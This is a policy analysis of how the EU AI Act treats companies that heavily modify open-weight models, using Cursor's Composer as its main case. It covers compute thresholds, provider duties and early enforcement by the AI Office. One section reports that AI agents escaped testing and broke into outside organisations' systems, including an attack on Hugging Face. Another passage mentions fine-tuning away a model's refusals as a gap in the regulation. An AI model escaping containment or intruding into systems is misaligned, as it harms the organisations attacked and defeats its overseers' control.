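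For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, a model removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's original tests. Cursor could produce many such tasks without finding more human-written code, so a shortage of data does not have to limit how heavily a company modifies a model.

### Nine times and seventeen times the line

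The comparison with the one-third line needs only the base model's share of the total:

modification ÷ original compute = (1 − base share) ÷ base share

For Composer 2, this ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and for Composer 2.5 it is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. The threshold is one third, so Cursor's ratio was about nine times the threshold for the first model and about seventeen times for the second.

The totals depend on how much compute Moonshot used. Its two pre-training runs took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) also lists 700 billion tokens of training on long texts and videos, which brings the figure to about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last row of the table uses a lower base of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in case Cursor counted only the original K2 run.

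| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's training, as a multiple of the base | 3 | 5.7 |
| Cursor's training, as a multiple of the one-third line | 9 | 17 |
| Cursor's training (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, with the full K2.5 base (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, with only the original K2 run as the base (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

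All four totals are above the systemic-risk threshold.

Cursor's plans for its next model provide a rough check on its figures. The company said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. Ten times Composer 2.5's 4.0 × 10²⁵ is 4 × 10²⁶, slightly below Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. A company training on SpaceX's data centres could plausibly use that much, so Cursor's figures are at least consistent with one another.

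### Whether Cursor meant FLOP

Neither Robinson nor the product page defines "compute". If all of Cursor's training of Composer 2 had been reinforcement learning, at eight operations per active parameter for each token, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 70 trillion tokens. That is more than twice what Moonshot used in pre-training, and a surprising amount for a company of Cursor's size. The true number would be lower, because this rule of thumb leaves out the extra computation that long texts need, and a single attempt at one of Cursor's tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Robinson may also have been comparing chip hours or money rather than FLOP.

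This could make a large difference. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, and a budget might include the virtual machines, which add to the cost but contribute few FLOP. Suppose Moonshot achieved 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed and Cursor 15 per cent. If Robinson's figure compared time on equally fast chips, Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 would fall from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still more than three times the line, but the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, only a little above the systemic-risk threshold.

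Composer 2 would fall below the one-third line only if Robinson's figure for Cursor's FLOP were nine times the true value. The total would fall below 10²⁵ if the figure were about 4.5 times the true value. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Cursor meets the criterion for becoming a provider, but less safe to conclude that Composer 2 is in the systemic-risk class. For Composer 2.5, the margin for error is almost twice as large on both.

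The Decoder reports that a quarter of the *pre-training* came from the base. If so, Cursor's share of the total compute would be even larger, because its reinforcement learning would come on top. But Robinson was referring to all the compute behind the final model, so the lower figure for Cursor's share is the better one to use.

### Which operations count

K2.5 was probably not a systemic-risk model, so the European Commission would apply the one-third criterion only to compute that directly updates the weights. Compute for continued pre-training clearly counts. In reinforcement learning, compute for the training passes also counts, but Cursor could argue that generating the model's attempts at tasks is a separate step that doesn't change the weights.

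Generating text takes about two of the eight operations per parameter. If Cursor had used all its compute for reinforcement learning and had trained on everything the model generated, excluding text generation would reduce Composer 2's compute from nine times the threshold to just under seven times. If Cursor had discarded some of the output before training, the figure would be lower still. Cursor would have to exclude eight ninths of its compute to fall below the threshold.

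The systemic-risk threshold applies to cumulative compute, so all the attempts should count, but training a separate model to score them should not. The compute used to train K2.5 also counts, but it matters only for the lowest estimate of Composer 2, because Cursor's own training exceeds 10²⁵ in the other three cases.

The guidelines leave a gap here, because their section on modified systemic-risk models covers only base models already classified as posing systemic risk, and K2.5 probably wasn't. Cursor would have to be covered under the ordinary rules. The one-third criterion makes it the provider of a general-purpose model, and that model's cumulative compute then triggers the same presumption that applies to any other provider's model. Cursor might reply that recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. But the presumption in the Act depends on the compute used to train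 the model, regardless of who did the training, and Cursor used most of that compute.

### Whether a coding model is general enough

Cursor's best defence is probably that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained Composer 2 only on code, and that the model couldn't help with a tax return or write a poem. The Commission accepts that a model can be too narrow for the rules to cover, even if its training run was large. Its examples include models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or play chess.

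But a programming assistant does far more than any of those. The Commission treats code as text, and it normally considers a model general-purpose if it generates text and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Cursor's technical report lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among Composer's common uses. It also describes the added training data as dominated by code, which is a weaker claim than Sanger's. K2.5 had already been trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text and images.

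Heavy training on one subject can still weaken a model's other abilities. Cursor has published only coding results for Composer, so the capability profiles that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed would help show whether this happened. If Composer scored about as well as K2.5 on comprehension and general reasoning, the defence would fail. If it had lost most of those abilities, Cursor's training could have taken it outside the rules for general-purpose models, despite using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold.

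Cursor could also accept that Composer is general-purpose and contest the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The evidence is mixed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a newsletter article, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. That places it among the most advanced models for programming, but the index doesn't cover other subjects.

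### Whether Cursor has placed a model on the market

Customers use Composer through Cursor's own products and can't download it, but that doesn't exempt it from the Act. The Commission considers a model to be on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and sells that product, and it treats a model inside a chatbot or mobile app the same way. It doesn't matter that Cursor is American, as long as it supplies the product to customers in the EU.

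Fireworks does not seem to be the modifier, although Moonshot's post refers to a "hosted" reinforcement learning platform, which sounds like the hosted fine-tuning that OpenAI and Google offer. According to the technical report, Cursor ran the training itself and calculated the new weights. After every step, it sent the changes to Fireworks, whose machines used them to generate the next attempts. Cursor therefore controlled the weights, which is the factor the Commission singles out for deciding who modified a model.

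Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had finished buying it. The duties fall on whichever company markets the model under its own name, so the sale might change who has to meet them but wouldn't end them. Both Composer models came out after August 2025, so they don't qualify for the grace period for older models.

This analysis applies the Commission's published criteria to a company's public statements. It isn't a finding by the AI Office or a court, and either might weigh the facts differently. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 describes training methods and prices in detail but doesn't mention the AI Act, so we can't tell from it whether the company considers itself a provider.

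### Derivatives of Llama 3.1 405B

Several organisations have fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, the clearest case of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The best-known results are Tulu 3 405B from AI2, a non-profit research institute, Hermes 4 405B from Nous Research, and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra. If one of these developers had used more than a third of Llama's original training compute, it would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model, because Llama is already in that class.

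That is unlikely. The line for Llama is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes more than 5 trillion tokens of further training on the full model. A run of 200 billion tokens would already be very large for this kind of work, and it would use:

6 × 405 billion × 200 billion = 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 1/26 of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add some compute for generating drafts, but the developers would need to have trained on a far larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning to reach the threshold.

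The design of the base model explains much of the contrast with Cursor. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while K2.5 uses 32 billion, so the same budget pays for almost 13 times as many tokens on K2.5. K2.5's threshold is also lower, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of Llama's. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and 15 per cent utilisation, reaching the threshold would cost about $7.5 million for K2.5 and nearly $50 million for Llama.

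A company is therefore much more likely to become a provider by modifying an efficient model below the systemic-risk threshold than by modifying one above it. If it trains the model heavily enough, as Cursor seems to have done, the modified model can still end up in the systemic-risk class.

### Services that train open-weight models for others

Companies can also rent much of what they need for this work. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning large open-weight models, and Fireworks supplied the machines that generated Composer's training attempts. Cursor updated the model on those machines by sending only the changes to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, the changes came to a few gigabytes at each step, small enough to send to data centres in the United States and Europe through ordinary cloud storage.

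These services make heavy modification easier, but most of their customers probably modify models very little. If the water company trained K2.5 on its 15 million tokens of letters, it would use 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/700,000 of the line. A customer would need more than 10 trillion tokens to reach the line by supervised training, and a host would certainly notice a job that large.

Companies that rent machines also need expertise. Cursor wrote its own low-level software for the chips, built a system that could start more than 500 virtual machines a second in each cluster, and credits a research team of 54 people. Few companies that fine-tune a model for customer service would attempt anything similar.

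### How common heavy modification may be

Cursor's case shows that a company can pass the one-third threshold without first training a large model from scratch. There is no list of modifications from which to calculate how common this is, because companies that fine-tune open-weight models don't have to report their modifications to anyone until they become providers.

Publicised cases are also a poor sample. Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to The Decoder, and many of them were programmers who could recognise traces of another model. Even so, Cursor had not volunteered the name of its base model, and it revealed the compute share only when challenged. A company that modified a model for its own staff, or for a few industrial customers, might never face the same questions. But companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on training usually want customers to know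 about it, so there may not be many hidden cases on Cursor's scale.

Many companies smaller than Cursor, which had annual revenue of more than $2 billion according to The Indian Express, could afford the roughly $7.5 million needed to reach K2.5's threshold. But they would also need a task that rewards so much training. Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because software can check the answers automatically. A law firm or a hospital has fewer tasks that can be checked this way.

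Companies that can afford heavy modification may stop needing someone else's model. Robinson said in March that Cursor would do its own full pre-training in future. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that by June the company was training a model without an open-weight base, using ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. Cursor would be the original provider of that model, so the one-third threshold would not apply. Because Cursor intends the model to work beyond coding, it would also have little chance of arguing that the model is too narrow for the Act.

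## Enforcement so far and whom the systemic-risk duties reach

Neither Cursor nor any other company that modified someone else's model appears in the published accounts of the EU's first enforcement steps. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not fine their providers until August 2026. Since then, it has mainly sent questions to original developers.

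### When the rules apply

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to comply with the Act when they put a new model on the EU market. The Commission could not fine anyone during the first year, and it promised to assume good faith from companies that had signed the Code of Practice but hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

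That last date affects fine-tuning because Llama 3.1 405B, the clearest example of a downloadable systemic-risk model, came out in 2024, so Meta has until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta also hasn't signed the Code. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gets no extra time.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what the AI Office can do. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and use its formal powers where talks aren't enough.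 If a provider fixes a problem during those talks, the public may never hear about it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is close to the process but not neutral. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is probably when the news came out, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

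One set of requests covered how providers keep their models secure, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. The other covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

Virkkunen put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That roughly matches the total of more than 30 in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq gives "more than 30" for copyright alone, but that figure appears to be the total for both categories.

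At first the Commission named no recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The reports don't name the Chinese companies, but missing training summaries may indicate which ones received the copyright questions. In early August AIAL, a research group in Ireland, looked for the summaries, which the Act requires, and found 39, with about 20 models still lacking one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a published summary, and mentions Moonshot and DeepSeek among those with recent models. Either could have been on the Commission's list, although AIAL counted models and the Commission counted companies.

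It's unclear how much legal force the letters had. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", but Rhein-Zeitung describes them as binding. Mondaq says a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but that model providers can be fined for ignoring a request. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the legal form of the letters wasn't public in mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

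### Escaped agents and a second round of questions

The safety questions followed incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during testing. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the AI Office's Scientific Panel to discuss such cases. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times, and its alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

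The text of Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes requests for information, which come before any investigation, though its headline and some others announced an investigation. The Commission followed up on 6 November by asking the same two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first questions, and spoke of investigations only as a possibility. The Commission doesn't appear to have found a breach or fined any model provider under these rules by early December.

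The companies may dispute that the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers think the escapes fall outside it. A Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but told reporters that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The Act can also apply to a company that retrains a model for its own use and never sells it. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. The water company could meet this test even if it used a heavily modified model only to decide whose supply to cut off.

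### The missing list

Under *Article 52(6)* of the AI Act, the European Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't set a deadline for publication, and by early December 2026 the Commission didn't appear to have published a list.

As a result, someone who modifies a model and has to rely on the Commission's fallback compute figures may not know whether to use the figure for systemic-risk models or the one for other models, which is a hundred times lower.

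Classifying models has been a low priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document put off the criteria for designating models. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. A list published now might therefore quickly go out of date, or include many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

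The AI Office seems to have a working idea of who belongs on the list. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, which officials could only have sent after deciding who those providers were. The group is small, with about ten companies on the safety side. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, its members can only be guessed at.

### Whether anyone has questioned a modifier

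Every recipient identified so far develops its own models. But the Commission hasn't published the full list, and notifications aren't public. Cursor may have notified the Commission, it may have concluded that Composer is too narrow to count, or perhaps nobody has asked.

The Commission acted quickly, using its new powers within about three weeks, and it included Chinese companies as well as American ones. Its early actions are much weaker evidence of how it will treat modifiers, because it started with the developers of the most advanced models and with companies whose training summaries were plainly missing. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". If she is right, these months set the tone for enforcement against a handful of large developers, where she wanted the effort to go.

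The AI Office would also struggle to find a modifier that passed the one-third criterion without announcing it. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents at AI companies from the press, even though those companies have to report them. An unannounced modification would be even harder to notice, and Cursor's use of Kimi came to light only because outsiders recognised it. The AI Office now has a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Employees would probably be the best source, because they know how much compute a training run used.

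A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 more if the 2027 budget allows it.

### Who owes what

Who has which duties depends on whether the weights are open and how heavily someone changes them. The table assumes that any systemic-risk model came out after 2 August 2025, so its provider already has to comply.

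| Situation | Original developer | Company that uses or modifies the model | What the AI Office can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systemic-risk model, no fine-tuning | All the systemic-risk duties | No model duties | The model itself, through the developer |
| Closed systemic-risk model, ordinary hosted fine-tuning | All the systemic-risk duties, probably for fine-tuned versions too | No model duties | The model and its fine-tuned versions, through the developer or host |
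| Open-weight systemic-risk model, modified below the one-third line | All the systemic-risk duties | No model duties | Further official downloads, but not existing copies |
| Open-weight model below 10²⁵ FLOP, pushed above it by a modification that passes the one-third line | Ordinary duties, with exemptions if it is open source | All the systemic-risk duties for the modified model | The modified model, if the modifier keeps the weights |

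If Google sells Gemini 4 Argon only for prompting, without fine-tuning, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, Google has all the model duties. Its customers can still acquire duties for the products they build. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that writes a prompt for a general-purpose chatbot, feeds it CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't changed any weights.

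CERRE finds it harder to classify a company that buys the same chatbot for all its staff, some of whom use it to compare job candidates. As this case shows, duties for AI systems depend on how the systems are used, while duties for models depend mostly on compute. National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems. The AI Office is in charge only if the same company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

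When the water company fine-tunes a closed model on its letters through the developer's hosted service, the developer can usually still inspect the new version or switch it off. In August, the AI Office asked providers how they monitor models after release. To answer fully, a developer with a fine-tuning service would almost certainly have to cover the versions its customers have trained.

GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud is a slightly more awkward case. OpenAI has the duties as the original provider, but Microsoft runs the service, so OpenAI needs Microsoft's cooperation to find and stop a dangerous version. The AI Office can at least identify both companies.

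**An open-weight systemic-risk model, lightly modified.** This is where the rules leave a gap. Suppose that Kimi K3 is in the systemic-risk class, as it very probably is, and someone trains away its refusals with 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

6 × 104 billion × 5 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The one-third threshold for K3 would be at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a million times as much. The modifier can publish the new version without testing it, notifying the Commission or telling Moonshot. If someone then uses it in an attack, the modifier has no duty as a model provider to report the incident.

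Moonshot still has to assess and reduce the risks of K3, including foreseeable ones from fine-tuning, and to report serious incidents it learns of. But it can't see what people do with their copies. If the AI Office demanded a recall, Moonshot could take the files off its own pages and ask other sites to do the same, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working model. A fine might make Moonshot more careful with its next release, but it wouldn't affect existing copies of K3.

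The Commission has some power over the modifier, because it can consider the change in risk as well as compute. But it would first have to find the modifier, and then explain why it had suggested in its own FAQ that such a company wasn't a provider.

The modifier may have duties as the provider of an AI system. Since August 2026, if it puts the model in a chatbot, the chatbot has had to tell people they are talking to a machine. Text, images and other output need machine-readable marks, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on the same date, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The main rules for high-risk systems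 follow in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028.

Williams and colleagues point out that EU data protection law also applies to personal data used for fine-tuning, which would include the names and unpaid bills in the water company's letters. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for digital products. All of these rules can be used against a careless or abusive product, but none requires the modifier to check whether its model has become better at designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Someone who uploads only weights may even escape the rules for systems, because under recital 97 of the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

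Cursor's Composer seems to be an example of a smaller open-weight model that has been heavily modified. If Cursor's figures are right and Composer is general-purpose, then Cursor, or SpaceX as its new owner, has all the systemic-risk duties for the model. The AI Office would have real leverage, because Cursor keeps the new weights and sells the model only inside its own products. The office would probably also supervise those products, since one company would be providing both the model and the system.

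The modifier gets little help with these duties from the original developer. If K2.5 was below the threshold, Moonshot had no reason to carry out a systemic-risk assessment that Cursor could build on. A developer of a genuinely open-source model below the threshold doesn't have to supply technical documentation to downstream companies either. The modifier may have to assess a model without knowing much about the trillions of tokens it was originally trained on.

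If a modification brings total training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP but stays below the one-third threshold, as could easily happen with DeepSeek V4 Pro, there may be no one with systemic-risk duties for the resulting model. A company that crosses the one-third threshold and then publishes its new weights becomes the original provider for everyone who later modifies them, and it cannot recall copies, just as Moonshot cannot recall copies of K3.

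### Developers outside the EU

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the AI Office also has to reach developers with no office in Europe. The Act's main tool for this is the authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that these developers must appoint before putting a model on the market. The representative holds the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. Moonshot would need one for K3, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

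A representative gives the AI Office someone to contact but has no control over the weights. Some developers may not appoint one. The missing training summaries suggest this risk, because open-source developers have to publish those too, and AIAL found only one from a Chinese company. A fine is a weak threat against a developer that gives its weights away and has few customers or assets in Europe. It is a stronger threat against a company like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models and presumably wants European business.

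Hosting platforms are easier to find than many of the developers who use them. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the company that uploads it to a repository, not the repository itself. The AI Office could ask a site like Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model, but its powers over models apply mainly to their providers. It could also press cloud companies that offer ready-to-use copies of open-weight models, since they have offices and customers in the EU. These companies could stop serving a model, though a capable modifier could still run it on its own chips.

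The Commission has recently used a different law to put pressure on distributors. When the ban on "nudification" apps took effect in December, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times reported. They had to explain how they keep such apps from spreading. This approach suits apps that most people find through a few large services. It would work less well for model weights, which can also spread through small websites and file-sharing networks.

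Under the guidelines, when a model reaches the EU inside another company's product, the original developer normally remains the provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of its model in products for that market, the company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider.

This can produce odd results. Suppose a developer in Asia publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and forbids any use in products for the EU. If the water company ignores the ban and sells other utilities a chatbot based on the model, it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model without having trained anything. If the developer had allowed European use, the water company could have fine-tuned the model with 30 per cent of the original training compute and had no obligations as a model provider.

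The rule has a sensible purpose. Without it, a developer that had tried to stay out of Europe could be liable for a product it had forbidden, or nobody would be responsible for the model. But the new provider may be the company least able to meet the duties, since it would have to document and assess a model it knows only from the outside. In practice, the rule probably deters companies from using excluded models. It also lets developers easily shift their duties to others by adding a sentence to a licence.

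It isn't clear whether Meta's Llama 4 licence meets the test, because it shuts out European developers but not Europeans who use other companies' products. The answer matters little for the Llama 4 models released so far, but it would matter if Meta or another developer used the same terms for a much larger model.

### Regulating modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford set out three approaches in March 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines.

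Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test their versions for new dangerous capabilities and report the risks and incidents they find. A regulator could then step in when the original developer's safeguards have failed. In the K3 example, only this approach would oblige the person who removed the refusals to do anything.

The problem is that there are so many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and most do nothing dangerous. OpenAI's customers alone had trained hundreds of thousands of models. If the AI Office had to look at just 100,000, each of its 34 compliance staff would have nearly 3,000. Small companies would be burdened most, and many modifiers know too little about the original model to judge its risks. Williams and colleagues would therefore apply such duties only to a subset of modifiers, ideally those likely to raise risk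 to an unacceptable level. The one-third criterion selects a subset, but it would not cover whoever removed K3's refusals.

Another approach is to make original developers limit what others can do to their models, for instance by blocking some kinds of fine-tuning or building in safeguards. These developers are few, they have money and expertise, and the Act already regulates them. This approach works well for hosted fine-tuning, because the developer can enforce its limits. Williams and colleagues object that no developer can predict every modification, that a regulator might be unable to act directly when the developer's measures fail, and that nervous developers might restrict harmless uses too.

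The developer of an open-weight model can write limits on fine-tuning into the licence, but the defences researchers have tested so far don't stop a determined person from fine-tuning the weights. A rule that required effective limits would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. A ban might be justified for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, but it would be a much bigger decision than regulating fine-tuning, and legislators should make it openly.

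Finally, governments could impose no new rules on modifiers and rely on voluntary guidance and existing law. They could clarify when someone who modifies a model has to pay for the harm it causes. This keeps the rules narrow and costs the water company nothing. A company with a reputation and assets to protect would probably follow good guidance, but an anonymous uploader wouldn't. Courts can award damages only after the harm has happened and someone has traced it to a defendant who can pay.

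Regulators can still use existing law against large companies. After sexualised images made with the Grok tool appeared on X, the Commission started investigating the company under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). It could do so because X is a large platform and has duties under that Act that most people who fine-tune open-weight models don't have.

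Williams and colleagues recommend combining the approaches, with guidance for developers and modifiers, some duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification, and targeted rules for modifiers if those duties prove insufficient. The EU's arrangement is fairly close to this. It puts most of the burden on the original developers and applies the model duties to modifiers only if they use enormous amounts of compute, which few do.

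They also want governments to keep monitoring what modifiers do, so they can tell when more rules are needed. The AI Office is poorly placed to do this because modifiers below the one-third threshold don't have to report anything to it. It could learn a lot by testing popular modified versions of open-weight models, which it can download without permission. The Commission said in September that it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It described them as a way to check developers' claims, but officials could also use them to fine-tune a downloadable model and see how little training it takes to make it dangerous.
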